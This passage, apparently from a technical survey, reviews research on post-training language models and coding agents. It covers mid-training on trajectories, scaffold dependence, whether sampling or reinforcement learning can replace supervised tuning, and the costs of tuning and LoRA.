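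NVIDIA's mid-training stage processes 256,000 tokens at a time. About 41% of its data is code changes with the discussion around them, another 20% is whole repositories, and only 10% is agent trajectories. NVIDIA reserves the best trajectories for supervised tuning and uses the rest, including those from older teacher models, in mid-training.

On Nemotron 3.5 Lightning, a model with 30 billion parameters, 500 billion tokens of mid-training raised SWE-bench Verified from 60.7% to 64.5%. The score on a version with other programming languages rose from 55.8% to 62.8%. Both the original model and the mid-trained one then had identical supervised tuning on 100 billion tokens, so the difference comes from the extra stage. A smaller experiment with 100 billion tokens of mid-training tested what the trajectories contribute. These are scores after the same supervised tuning, in percent:

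| Mid-training | SWE-bench Verified | SWE-bench Multilingual | Terminal-Bench 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.7 | 55.9 | 22.9 |
| Without trajectories | 60.5 | 57.1 | 18.5 |
| With trajectories | 63.5 | 59.6 | 25.1 |

Trajectories made up a tenth of the data and produced most of the improvement. Each row reports a single training run, and the researchers warn that differences of one or two points may be noise. The natural data on its own may therefore have added nothing to these scores.

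Mid-training didn't make supervised tuning unnecessary. After a shorter tuning stage of 33 billion tokens, the mid-trained model scored 57.9% on SWE-bench Verified, below the 59.7% that the original model reached with the full 100 billion. On the multilingual version, the mid-trained model was slightly ahead, 56.8% against 55.9%. Mid-training can replace some tuning for some tasks, but nobody compared it with using the same number of tokens for longer tuning.

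A larger Nemotron model had mixed results after 280 billion tokens of mid-training and full tuning. Its score rose from 11.7% to 15.7% on DeepSWE, the set of long, newly written tasks, and by 3 points on a web-search benchmark, but fell by one or two points on two other coding tests.

### Moving a tuned model to another scaffold

Each trajectory teaches a model both a way of solving a problem and the commands of one scaffold. To separate the two, *SKT* (2026) tuned Qwen3.5-9B on trajectories from one scaffold and tested it in another. The tuned model scored 4.35 to 9.86 points higher than the untuned model. Across four comparisons, this gain was 49% to 58% of the gain from training on the test scaffold's own trajectories.

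In *DCAS*, Thangarajah, Chen and Hassan (2026) ran several coding models in four scaffolds on SWE-bench Verified. Their "base" models, Qwen3-32B and Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct, are released chat models with no further agent tuning. The other four models in the table started from these two or their close relatives.

| Model | OpenHands | Claude Code | OpenCode | mini-swe-agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 29.0 | 23.2 | 18.4 | 8.0 |
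| SWE-Lego-32B | 52.6 | 44.2 | 8.4 | 37.6 |
| SERA-32B | 54.2 | 33.4 | 35.8 | 26.4 |
| Nex-N1-32B | 50.5 | 50.8 | 26.2 | 15.6 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct | 25.2 | 26.8 | 27.6 | 14.0 |
| SWE-Rebench-30B | 49.7 | 46.0 | 35.8 | 20.4 |

The tuned models' scores vary by more points across scaffolds, and Thangarajah and colleagues conclude from this that tuning causes the dependence on a scaffold. But Qwen3-32B's score falls by almost three-quarters between OpenHands and mini-swe-agent, a larger proportional drop than SERA's or Nex-N1's between their best and worst scaffolds. The developers of the tuned models also reported the OpenHands scores themselves and may have used more favourable settings.

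In 15 of the 16 comparisons, the tuned model beat the untuned one in the same scaffold. The exception was SWE-Lego, which scored 8.4% in OpenCode. OpenCode's parser could not read the model's tool calls, so most runs contained no usable action. Tuning had taught the model skills that were useful in other scaffolds, but the format of its tool calls hid them in OpenCode.

Even strong commercial models depend on their scaffold to some extent. The survey *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026) lists scores for Claude Sonnet 4 ranging from 64.9% in mini-swe-agent to 72.7% in Anthropic's own set-up. This 7.8-point gap is much smaller than the 29 points that SWE-Rebench-30B lost.

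Tuning can also make a model worse. In *CoTrace* (2026), supervised tuning lowered a model's score on SWE-bench Lite, a smaller set of bug reports, from 34.7% to 24.7% when it ran in mini-swe-agent. In a scaffold that the researchers had developed together with the model, the tuned version solved 35.0% and ended 64 tasks without a patch, down from 155. The untuned model also did better in a scaffold adapted to it, so there is little sign that supervised tuning helped on these tasks.

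The gain may also disappear without a scaffold. *Don't Claim Benchmark-Oriented Optimization Improves General Coding Capability* (2026) took models trained on trajectories from the SWE-agent scaffold and tested them on writing single methods for a large Python project. Inside the scaffold, they beat the untuned model. When writing the method directly, the tuned 32-billion-parameter model scored 66.6%, which was no better than the untuned one but higher than its own 39.6% in a ten-step agent run.

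### Renaming the actions

Two scaffolds differ in many ways at once, but Gu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What Do Agents Learn from Trajectory-SFT*, changed only the names of the actions. They used 16 environments, mostly outside software, including online shopping, household chores and science experiments. In one version, "click" became "press". In another, meaningless symbols replaced the action names. The prompt still explained what every action did, so an agent that understood the tools should have been able to use them under their new names.

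Gu and colleagues tested models before and after tuning on trajectories from these environments. The table shows averages over the two renamed versions. WebShop is the online shop, SciWorld simulates science experiments, and ALFWorld is the text game about household chores.

| Model and environment | Original names: untuned | Tuned | New names: untuned | Tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, WebShop | 10.8 | 86.4 | 13.9 | 82.6 |
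| Qwen3-8B, SciWorld | 60.1 | 86.2 | 53.0 | 63.3 |
| Qwen3-8B, ALFWorld | 46.0 | 51.0 | 49.5 | 37.0 |
| Gemma3-4B, WebShop | 28.3 | 85.8 | 13.8 | 62.8 |
| Gemma3-4B, SciWorld | 48.3 | 82.2 | 41.8 | 52.1 |
| Gemma3-4B, ALFWorld | 7.5 | 30.5 | 6.0 | 7.5 |

With the actions renamed, Qwen kept about nine-tenths of its gain from tuning in the shop, so most of what it had learned about shopping there did not depend on the names. It kept about two-fifths of its gain in SciWorld. In ALFWorld, Gemma lost nearly all of its gain, and Qwen did worse than before tuning. In another version of the shop, an older tuned model based on Llama 2 dropped from 61.2 to below 5, while GPT-3.5 did slightly better with the new names.

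In the records, a tuned agent in the shop kept writing "click" after the environment had listed "find" and "press" as the only valid commands. In ALFWorld, agents kept writing "go to" after the command had changed to "navigate to", despite repeated error messages. Untuned models almost never made this mistake.

To measure the habit, Gu and colleagues offered both names at once, with identical effects, and counted how often an agent used each:

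$$\text{IR} = \exp\left(\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\log\frac{n_k^{\text{old}}+1}{n_k^{\text{new}}+1}\right)$$

$K$ is the number of tasks, and the two counts are how many times the agent uses the old and new names on task $k$. An agent that uses the old name nine times and the new one once on every task scores 10/2, or 5. A score of 1 normally means no preference, although an agent that uses neither name also scores 1. In SciWorld, tuning raised Gemma3-4B's score from 0.88 to 7.69 and Qwen3-8B's from 0.53 to 2.65.

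Longer training sometimes weakened the model's reliance on the original names. When Gu and colleagues tuned Qwen3-8B for eight passes through another dataset, its score on database tasks at first rose with the original names and fell with the new ones, but the score with the new names later recovered. Someone tracking only the score with the original names could easily have stopped training when the model was most sensitive to the name change.

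### Training on several scaffolds

An obvious remedy is to collect trajectories from many scaffolds. NVIDIA's mid-training data covers more than ten, and the benefit was largest outside OpenHands, the scaffold the researchers used for their main tests. With supervised tuning alone, Nemotron 3.5 Lightning scored 59.7% in OpenHands and averaged 45.8% in five other scaffolds. Adding mid-training with trajectories raised these scores to 63.5% and 59.0%, narrowing the gap from about 14 points to fewer than 5. Mid-training without trajectories raised the average in the other five by only 2 points.

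Some of those five, such as Codex and Claude Code, also supplied training trajectories, so part of the improvement comes from direct practice rather than transfer. The study also did not compare this training with training on the same number of trajectories from a single scaffold. Training on varied trajectories does not guarantee consistent performance across scaffolds. Nex-N1 was trained on trajectories in several formats but still scored 50.8% in Claude Code and 15.6% in mini-swe-agent.

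Thangarajah and colleagues attribute the drops in the table to differences in how scaffolds organize planning. Asking two of the tuned models to write a plan before starting raised their scores by only about 2 points, far less than most of the drops. Plans from a stronger model helped more, but they can also contain part of the solution. The researchers then tuned a model on just 576 successful Claude Code trajectories, each beginning with a written plan, and report consistent gains in scaffolds the model had not trained on.

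## Can sampling or reinforcement learning replace supervised tuning?

Sampling methods and reinforcement learning can work without the written responses that supervised tuning needs. Sampling keeps the weights fixed and uses more computation on each question. In mathematics, both methods bring out ability that a base model rarely shows in a single attempt, and reinforcement learning can teach a base model to finish its answers. Some models still learn much more from reinforcement learning after a very small amount of supervised tuning. Whether either method can replace supervised tuning for agents is mostly untested, because the main studies began with models that already had instruction tuning.

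### How a base model catches up over many attempts

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025; not the MAmmoTH team) compared base models with the same models after reinforcement learning. The mathematics experiments used Llama-3.1-8B and several Qwen2.5 models, and applied reinforcement learning without supervised tuning first. The trained models did better on a single attempt, but with tens or hundreds of attempts per problem, the base models overtook them on every benchmark. On Minerva, which includes many physics problems, the 32-billion-parameter base model led by about 9 points at 128 attempts.

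To see how this can happen, suppose training raises the success rate on one problem from 30% to 90% and lowers it on another from 1% to 0.01%. Average accuracy on a single attempt rises from 15.5% to about 45%. With 256 attempts, the model will almost certainly solve the first problem both before and after training, but its chance of solving the second falls from 92% to 2.5%. Yue and colleagues found a similar pattern, with more problems having success rates near 100% after training and more having a rate of zero.

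They conclude that reinforcement learning makes solutions the base model could already produce more likely, and adds no new ones. The trained models solved almost no problems that the base models couldn't, and the base models gave the trained models' solutions a high probability. By contrast, distillation, which is supervised tuning on a stronger model's solutions, improved Qwen2.5-Math-7B however many attempts it was allowed. The solutions in that case were long ones by DeepSeek-R1. If this holds generally, reinforcement learning can't replace supervised tuning where a model needs methods that only a teacher can supply.

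The coding results are less relevant to base models. Both coding comparisons began with models that already had supervised tuning, because open-source developers had found reinforcement learning on coding base models unstable and not very effective.

### Why many attempts rarely help a user

Yue and colleagues use pass@k to measure what a model can do at all, and they say it doesn't measure practical usefulness. A user who samples k attempts still has to find the correct one.

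In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) used the 120 AIME problems from 2022 to 2025, with 16 attempts at each, to compare Qwen3-4B-Base with a version trained by reinforcement learning alone. The table gives percentages, and its middle row is the average of the published results for the four years.

| Measure | Base model | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| A single attempt is right | 10.0 | 19.3 |
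| The most common of 16 answers is right | 16.7 | 25.8 |
| At least one of 16 answers is right | 30.0 | 40.0 |

Without an answer key, a sensible way to choose is to take the most common answer. With 16 attempts, the base model reached 16.7% accuracy this way, still below the trained model's accuracy with one. In a larger run, each model solved between 61% and 62% of the problems at least once with 256 attempts, but nobody could use most of those solutions without already knowing the answers.

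Running tests is one way to choose among sampled programs, but someone who asks for a script to summarize shop orders usually has no tests and would have to write them or read every program.

### Objections to the catch-up result

A base model may also get some answers right by luck. With only 1,000 possible answers to an AIME problem, 1,024 random guesses would include the right one 64% of the time. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, therefore counted an attempt as correct only if both the reasoning and the answer were right. By this measure, a 32-billion-parameter model trained with reinforcement learning stayed ahead of its base model on AIME 2024 and 2025 at every number of attempts up to 1,024. The advantage was less clear on easier tests, and training brought no improvement on Minerva.

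The researchers used an 8-billion-parameter model to judge the reasoning, and they combined several verdicts because its verdicts sometimes changed when it was run again. Yue and colleagues had checked a few solutions by hand. Of the 25 hardest GSM8K problems that their base model solved, 24 had at least one properly reasoned solution, as did five of six AIME problems. Luck is therefore unlikely to explain most of the GSM8K result. Six problems are too few to show whether the same is true for AIME, where guessing is a bigger concern.

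Yang (2026), in *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real*, questioned whether the base models had really overtaken the trained ones. He re-tested nine public models with a statistical method that treats the whole curve as one comparison. Only one model's crossover was narrowly significant, and it was no longer significant after a correction for testing several models. Yue and colleagues had used four of the nine models. All four fell behind their base models on the plotted curves, but for three of them the drop could have been chance.

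The result also depended on the length limit for answers. For one model with 1.5 billion parameters, Yang found no crossover with a limit of 8,000 tokens, an uncertain one at 16,000 and a significant one at 32,000. The shorter limits cut off far more of the starting model's answers, which then counted as wrong. On 1,060 new competition problems with the longest limit, two small models scored lower than their starting models, but two with 7 billion parameters showed no clear loss.

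Where the loss was real, it came from 2% to 3% of the problems. For example, the starting model solved each of two AIME problems in 14 of 128 attempts. After reinforcement learning, the model solved the first in 105 attempts and the second in none. On problems like the second, it mostly repeated one wrong answer, often the starting model's most common mistake.

A fixed total can also hide problems that a model has newly learned to solve. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) followed problems that a base model had failed in all 256 attempts. Some became solvable during training, while a larger number of other problems became unsolvable. Part of this may be chance, because a model with a 0.2% success rate on a problem fails 256 times in a row about 60% of the time. Retesting the same model would therefore make some of these problems look newly solved.

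### Reinforcement learning and supervised tuning from the same base

Yang also ran the most direct comparison. Starting from Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, he trained four versions with GRPO on 8,000 problems and one with supervised tuning on the 1,405 of them that had reference solutions. He then tested all five on 3,000 new problems.

On a single attempt, supervised tuning raised accuracy by about 12 points, and GRPO raised it by about 23 in the one version with a reported figure. At around 200 attempts per problem, all four GRPO versions fell behind the base model, and at 4,096 attempts they solved 10 to 17 fewer problems than it did. Only one of these crossovers was significant by the stricter test. The version with supervised tuning stayed ahead of the base model throughout and solved 24 more problems at 4,096 attempts.

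For a user who wants one answer, reinforcement learning was the better replacement here, although it had more problems to train on. Supervised tuning did increase coverage, but by less than 1% of the problems. Over 256 attempts, the base model gave about 18 different answers per problem, compared with 8.6 after supervised tuning and about 4 after reinforcement learning with GRPO.

### Sampling from a sharpened distribution

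If reinforcement learning mostly makes good existing solutions more likely, a better sampling method might do the same without training. Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, tried to draw whole answers from a sharpened version of the base model's distribution. If the base model gives an answer $x$ probability $p(x)$, the new target is

$$p_{\text{sharp}}(x) \propto p(x)^{\alpha}$$

With $\alpha = 4$, their usual setting, an answer that was twice as likely as another becomes 16 times as likely.

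Lowering the temperature also sharpens the distribution, but it does so one token at a time. Suppose a model can start with step A, which leads to a single solution with a probability of 40%, or step B, which leads to three different solutions with a probability of 20% each. With $\alpha = 2$, low-temperature sampling weights the steps by $0.4^2$ and $0.6^2$, so it takes step B 69% of the time. Sharpening whole answers weights them by $0.4^2$ and $3 \times 0.2^2$, so it takes step A 57% of the time. Sharpening whole answers therefore favours a step that leads to one likely solution over a step that leads to several less likely ones.

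No program can list every possible answer, so Karan and Du approximate the target with the Metropolis–Hastings algorithm, a standard method in statistics:

1. The model writes a block of 192 tokens at a low temperature.
2. The program picks a random position in the text so far, and the model rewrites everything after it.
3. The program keeps the new version $x'$ or returns to the old version $x$, according to the probability below.
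4. After ten such rewrites, the model adds another block, and the process repeats until the answer is complete.

The probability of keeping the new version is

$$A = \min\left\{1,\ \frac{p(x')^{\alpha}\, q(x \mid x')}{p(x)^{\alpha}\, q(x' \mid x)}\right\}$$

Here $q(x' \mid x)$ is the chance that the rewriting step turns $x$ into $x'$. Including it corrects for the step's tendency to produce some versions more often than others. The method uses only the base model's probabilities, so it needs no answer key or test suite.

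The table gives single-answer accuracy in percent. The reinforcement learning row shows models trained with GRPO on problems from MATH.

| Method | Qwen2.5-Math-7B: MATH | HumanEval | Qwen2.5-7B: MATH | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sampling | 49.6 | 32.9 | 49.8 | 32.9 |
| Low temperature | 69.0 | 51.2 | 62.8 | 52.4 |
| Sharpened answers | 74.8 | 57.3 | 70.6 | 62.2 |
| Reinforcement learning | 78.5 | 53.7 | 74.0 | 56.1 |

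In mathematics, the new method came within four points of reinforcement learning, but lowering the temperature alone achieved about 60% to 80% of the method's gain over ordinary sampling. On HumanEval, a coding benchmark, the new method beat the models trained with reinforcement learning. This is only weak evidence about reinforcement learning for coding, because those models were trained that way only on mathematics.

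The rewriting takes a lot of compute. With $N$ rewrites per block, an answer of length $T$ and blocks of length $B$, the model generates about $NT/4B$ times as many tokens as usual. For the average MATH answer of 679 tokens, that is 8.84 times. The multiplier grows with the length of the answer, so a 6,500-token solution would need about 85 times as many tokens at the same settings.

A later test by Zhang and colleagues found little benefit on harder problems. The method raised three base models' scores on MATH by 2.4 to 3.5 points over sampling at a temperature of 0.6, but gave no consistent gain on AIME. Qwen3-4B-Base scored 9.6% on AIME 2024 with the method, 10.0% with standard sampling and 16.7% with greedy decoding, compared with 23.1% after reinforcement learning. Among long answers, the share with no final answer rose from 12.2% to 22.4%, and more got stuck in repetition.

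Researchers have since tried to use the rewrites more efficiently. *Reasoning with Sampling* (2026), a follow-up with the same main title, restarts answers where the next token is uncertain instead of at random positions. *Sample Where You Struggle* (2026) also concentrates computation on uncertain positions.

A method that needs much less compute did better on AIME. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, the trained model usually began with "Alright, I have this problem". When they made the base model begin with "Alright" and then continue on its own, its accuracy rose from 10.0% to 13.2%, about a third of the gain from reinforcement learning. The base model's score varied by about two points between runs, so the true effect could be smaller. Inserting "Wait" at fixed points, to imitate how the trained model checks its work, cut accuracy to 4.5%.

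### Reinforcement learning with no supervised start

DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, is the best-known case of reinforcement learning applied directly to a base model. Its training used GRPO, which compares a group of $G$ answers to the same problem. If answer $i$ has the reward $r_i$, 1 for right and 0 for wrong, its training signal, called the advantage, is

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

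If two of eight answers are right, each right answer has an advantage of about 1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58, so training also makes the wrong answers less likely.

As Wen and colleagues recount, R1-Zero did very well on AIME 2024, but its reasoning was hard to read and mixed languages. Checking only the final answer doesn't discourage this, because a confusing solution with the right answer earns the full reward. DeepSeek trained the successor, DeepSeek-R1, with a "cold start", a stage of supervised tuning before reinforcement learning. DeepSeek also reported that the R1-Zero approach worked poorly on a 32-billion-parameter model, while distillation worked very well.

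Wen and colleagues explain why the result depends on the base model. Let $p_c$ be the share of answers with correct reasoning. Let $\alpha$ now be the chance that correct reasoning leads to the right answer, and $\beta$ the chance that faulty reasoning does. In a large group, the average advantage of a correctly reasoned answer is

$$\frac{(1 - p_c)(\alpha - \beta)}{\sigma}$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the rewards. If faulty reasoning often reaches the right answer, $\alpha - \beta$ is small and training has little reason to prefer sound reasoning. Tuning on well-reasoned examples can widen the gap before reinforcement learning begins.

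Reinforcement learning can also teach a model the form of an answer without any supervised examples. In Yang's tests, the small base model Qwen2.5-1.5B hit the 8,000-token limit on 78% of its answers. Two public versions trained directly from this base model with reinforcement learning hit it on only 2% and 3%. An unfinished answer gets no reward, so the reward alone can teach a model to stop. The two trained versions' single-attempt accuracy was 26 and 42 points higher than the base model's, and much of that gain presumably came from finishing their answers.

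In *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026), short runs of reinforcement learning likewise mainly taught format, while much longer training also modestly improved reasoning. The researchers examined 29 GSM8K problems that the base model failed with greedy decoding but the trained model solved. When they sampled the base model 64 times on each problem, it solved all 29 at least once.

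### Eight wrong sums as a starting point

*Reinforcement Learning Unlearns Corrupted SFT Reasoning* tested how much of the supervised tuning data has to be correct when reinforcement learning follows. Misra, Vinod and Dai planted realistic errors in GSM8K's training solutions, such as adding where the problem required subtraction, and carried each error through the rest of the solution. They made 361 versions of the training data by varying the kind of error, its position and the share of bad examples. They used each version for supervised tuning of OLMo-2-1B, a small base model, and then for GRPO with the correct answers as the reward.

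After supervised tuning alone, average accuracy fell from 43.6% with clean data to 13.8% when every example was corrupted. These scores count a problem as solved if either of two attempts is right. After GRPO, accuracy rose to about 60% in every case, and even the worst version scored only 1.8 points below the clean one.

The researchers then removed nearly all the mathematics from the examples. Each "form-only" example consisted of a question asking for the sum of two numbers, one line of working, and the result after four hash signs. In the corrupted version, the sums were wrong (for example, 655 + 115 = 26).

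| Supervised start | Accuracy after GRPO, % |
|---|---|
| None | 35.0 |
| Full GSM8K solutions, all correct | 60.7 |
| 8 form-only examples with correct sums | 60.9 |
| 8 form-only examples with wrong sums | 69.3 |

Training on eight sums taught the model where to put its working and its answer. The sums were wrong, so they can't have taught it any arithmetic. At the reported settings, this training took only eight updates to the weights. The model then produced readable answers that the later training could reward.

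The ranking of the supervised starting points is less certain. Training on wrong sums is unlikely to work better than training on correct ones, so the eight-point difference between the last two rows is probably chance. If chance can produce a gap that large, the form-only lead over full solutions is uncertain too, though nearly all the other form-only versions also beat full solutions.

The low score without a supervised start may partly reflect the scoring, which accepted answers only in the exact format. With 32 attempts per problem, the model trained by GRPO alone reached 80.1%, less than 10 points behind the others. It could often produce a correct, properly formatted answer, but not reliably. The researchers didn't try putting the eight examples in the prompt during reinforcement learning, which could show whether the supervised stage has to change the weights.

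The result fits *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (Chu and colleagues, 2025), which describes supervised tuning as a way to stabilize the output format before reinforcement learning. But learning the format may be enough only if the model already has suitable methods for solving the problems. In *Select and Improve* (2026), researchers tuned models on solutions that reasoned forwards, backwards or in a mixture of both, then applied reinforcement learning to longer problems. Models that had seen only one method stopped improving at about 60% or 50%. The model trained on both improved further because it could learn which method suited each problem. OLMo had probably seen school arithmetic many times in pretraining, so it had less need to learn the methods from supervised tuning.

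### Can supervised tuning go on too long?

Reinforcement learning depends on variety, because a group of identical answers gives it nothing to compare. Long supervised tuning could therefore hurt it by making the model repeat the solutions it has copied. *Reinforcement Learning Unlearns Corrupted SFT Reasoning* cites Chu and colleagues' finding that excessive tuning encourages memorization and limits later exploration. It also cites work by Kang and colleagues (2026) in which high scores after supervised tuning did not always lead to high scores after reinforcement learning.

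Its own results are consistent with this but don't isolate the effect of length. A model tuned on full solutions received about 7,000 updates before GRPO, while one tuned on eight short sums received eight. The content of the examples also differed, so either difference could explain the lower final score. The researchers also found almost no correlation between accuracy before and after GRPO across their 361 versions. This is weak evidence because final accuracy barely varied between versions, leaving little variation for any earlier score to predict.

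A supervised stage is best judged by the model's score after reinforcement learning. Making the stage as short as possible is not always right, since long supervised tuning brought nearly all of the improvement in the coding agent SWE-Master.

### Agents that never succeed

If all $G$ attempts in a group fail, every reward and advantage is zero, and the model learns nothing from that task. With a success rate of $p$ per attempt, this happens with probability $(1-p)^G$. For an agent that succeeds once in a thousand runs, 99.2% of groups of eight contain no success.

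The five base models that scored zero in the tests by Yu and colleagues would have earned no reward in that set-up. But in Qin and colleagues' scaffold, with a few borrowed opening steps, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B's base model had both successes and failures over eight runs on about 43% of the SWE-bench Verified tasks, and GRPO could have learned from those mixed results. Lack of reward therefore doesn't rule out reinforcement learning for the best recent base models, though each attempt takes many steps and far more compute than a mathematics answer.

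For weaker models, a little supervision can produce the first successes. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) finds reasoning problems at the edge of what the model can solve, gives teacher guidance on a small number of them, and lets reinforcement learning continue once some attempts succeed. Training for the web agent in *Orchard* was similar and began with about 400 teacher trajectories.

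An agent also gets new information from its tools, so reinforcement learning might add more ability for agents than it does in mathematics. *KARL* (2026) trains agents to find and use information, and the trained model's best of two attempts beat the starting model's best of 16. The starting model, GLM 4.5 Air, appears to be the tuned release.

*Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (Zhai, Shao and colleagues, 2026) compared reinforcement learning with supervised tuning on the same 200 problems. The agent searched a small collection of texts to answer questions. Some questions needed two searches in sequence, such as finding a film's director and then the director's nationality. Given 64 attempts at each of 100 such questions, the starting model solved 77 at least once, compared with 81 after reinforcement learning and 73 after supervised tuning.

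Reinforcement learning's lead over the starting model could easily be chance. The model gained five questions and lost one after this training, and a split at least that uneven would occur 22% of the time if gains and losses were equally likely. The lead over supervised tuning is more convincing, with nine questions solved only after reinforcement learning and one only after supervised tuning. But the supervised examples were search records assembled from the dataset's notes on which passages held the answer, and trajectories from a capable agent might have worked better. The starting model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, could already follow instructions and call a search tool, so reinforcement learning did not have to teach those skills from scratch.

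## What does tuning cost, and when is a prompt the better choice?

If a prompt and a tuned model perform equally well, the cheaper choice depends mainly on the number of calls. A short cached prompt costs so little per call that it can take hundreds of thousands of calls to recover the cost of even a $30 tuning run. But the two often differ in quality, and tuning can damage abilities that prompting doesn't affect.

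### What each method costs

Computation for a small tuning job is cheap. Rank and colleagues put the price of an H100 at $2.50 to $3 an hour, so each ten-hour run in PostTrainBench cost up to $30, and all 28 combinations of model and benchmark cost up to $840. The AI agents that found the data and wrote the training code cost extra: about $600 to $750 for Claude Opus 4.6, apparently for all 28 combinations. Failed attempts also use up time. When Claude Opus 4.5 tuned Gemma-3-4B for HumanEval, it first tried to train on 203,000 examples and lost nearly six of its ten hours when that attempt timed out.

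Professional tuning costs much more. *Tinker Model Pricing* (Huynh, 2026) lists a price of $0.44 per million tokens, from July 2026, for training Qwen3-8B on Tinker, a commercial tuning service. SWE-Master used five passes over 12,567 trajectories of at most 80,000 tokens each, for a total of at most about 5 billion tokens, or $2,200 at Tinker's price. The 100 billion tokens of supervised tuning in *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training* would cost $44,000. These are rough estimates because neither project trained Qwen3-8B, and they exclude the cost of producing the data.

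After training, the developer has to check that the model hasn't become worse at something else, keep it running on a server, and repeat the work when a better base model appears. Sometimes the provider decides when the work must be repeated. In October 2026 OpenAI announced that it would shut down GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and their "mini" versions on 14 January 2027. Customers' tuned versions will stop working the same day.

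A prompt needs no training, but its tokens add to the bill, delay the start of the answer and take up part of the context window on every call. A version of URIAL with eight examples uses about 2,000 tokens, twice as many as the standard one. Caching reduces the charge and the delay but doesn't free any context, and it works only if the prompt stays the same. As Lin and colleagues point out, a method that looks up new examples for each question has to process them each time.

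### The break-even number of calls

Tuning pays for itself once the savings on individual calls add up to its cost:

$$N^* = \frac{C}{s}, \qquad s = np - e$$

Here $N^*$ is the break-even number of calls, $C$ is the cost of tuning and $s$ is the saving per call. The prompt has $n$ tokens at a price of $p$ each, and $e$ is any extra cost per call of running the tuned model.

If a tuning run costs $30, cached tokens cost $0.10 per million, and the tuned model costs no more to run, then removing URIAL's 1,011-token prompt saves about a hundredth of a cent per call, and tuning breaks even after about 297,000 calls. In July 2026, LLM Reference's *Inkling on Tinker* listed Inkling, a model that customers can tune, at $0.374 per million cached tokens and $1.87 per million without caching.

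| Tuning cost | Price per million prompt tokens | Saving per call | Break-even calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| $30 | $0.10, cached | $0.00010 | 297,000 |
| $30 | $0.374, cached (Inkling) | $0.00038 | 79,000 |
| $30 | $1.87, not cached (Inkling) | $0.00189 | 16,000 |
| $1,030 | $0.10, cached | $0.00010 | 10.2 million |

The last row adds $1,000 for labor, a modest allowance for collecting data and testing the result. The $30 figure comes from models of up to about 4 billion parameters, and tuning a larger one would cost more. Agents reach the break-even point sooner than chatbots because every step is a separate call. At SWE-Master's average of 94 turns per task, an agent would make the 297,000 calls needed to break even in about 3,200 tasks.

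The extra running cost $e$ can exceed the saving. In Databricks' *Building State-of-the-Art Enterprise Agents 90x Cheaper with Automated Prompt Optimization*, GPT-4.1 with an improved prompt was about 20% cheaper to serve than a tuned GPT-4.1, at OpenAI's published price for tuned models, so the tuned model cost about 25% more. If the rest of a call costs $0.002, a 25% surcharge is $0.0005, five times the saving in the first row, and tuning would never pay for itself.

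This cost comparison assumes that prompting and tuning work equally well. In PostTrainBench's function-calling test, prompted base models almost always failed and tuned ones mostly succeeded, so saving a hundredth of a cent would not justify choosing the prompt. When a program can recognise correct answers, dividing the cost of a call by the success rate gives a fairer comparison. A method that is right half as often must then cost less than half as much per call to be cheaper. This calculation still leaves out the harm that a wrong answer can do.

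### LoRA: tuning a small set of added weights

Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) is the usual way to make tuning cheaper. It freezes the original weights and trains two small matrices beside each large one:

$$W' = W + \frac{\alpha}{r}BA$$

$W$ is an original weight matrix with $d_{\text{out}}$ rows and $d_{\text{in}}$ columns. $B$ has $d_{\text{out}}$ rows and $r$ columns, $A$ has $r$ rows and $d_{\text{in}}$ columns, and $\alpha$ is a fixed scaling factor. The rank $r$ sets the size of the adapter. Training changes only $A$ and $B$, which together have $r(d_{\text{in}} + d_{\text{out}})$ weights. $B$ starts at zero, so the model behaves exactly like the original when training begins.

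Full tuning of a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix changes 16.8 million weights. LoRA with a rank of 16 trains 131,072, or 0.8% as many. When LoRA is applied to every weight matrix in Llama-3.1-8B, it trains about 3 million weights at rank 1 and 700 million at rank 256, according to Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* (September 2025).

LoRA saves less computation than those percentages suggest, because training still has to run the model forwards and pass errors back through all of its layers. Per token, full tuning takes $3N^2$ multiplications for an $N$ by $N$ matrix, and LoRA takes $2N^2 + 6Nr$. In the example above, LoRA's total is 67% of full tuning's. The saving in memory is much larger. Full tuning usually needs about ten times as many processors as running the model, while LoRA needs only slightly more.

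Adapters also lower the cost of serving, since one server can hold a single copy of the original model and many customers' adapters. Each adapter adds a little computation to every call. *A Unified Study of LoRA Variants* (2026) notes that a developer can avoid this extra computation by merging the adapter into the original weights, though each merged model must then be stored as a full copy.

Thinking Machines compared LoRA with full tuning on Llama 3 and Qwen3 models, searching for the best learning rate in each case. LoRA matched full tuning on small and medium-sized instruction and reasoning datasets, provided it was applied to all the layers and the adapter was large enough for the data. When the data exceeded the adapter's capacity, the model learned more slowly. LoRA's best learning rate was about ten times that of full tuning, so a developer who reuses the full-tuning rate could wrongly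 conclude that LoRA is worse.

In reinforcement learning on mathematics, even a rank-1 adapter matched full tuning. The researchers attribute this to how little information the rewards carry. A right-or-wrong reward carries about one bit, so 10,000 problems with 32 attempts each supply at most 320,000 bits, about a tenth of the number of weights in the smallest adapter. Supervised examples carry far more information because the model learns from every token.

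Thinking Machines runs Tinker, so it has a commercial interest in cheap tuning, and its supervised experiments measured training loss instead of the accuracy of finished answers. Other evidence supports its results, with small exceptions. Baseten (2025), a model-hosting company, tuned models to write clinical notes and found that LoRA ranks of 8 and above matched full tuning with up to 30,000 examples, while ranks of 1 and 4 fell behind. *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* (2026) reports that LoRA trails full tuning by 0.7 to 1.9 points on tasks with more than 1,000 examples when both methods use the same training procedure.

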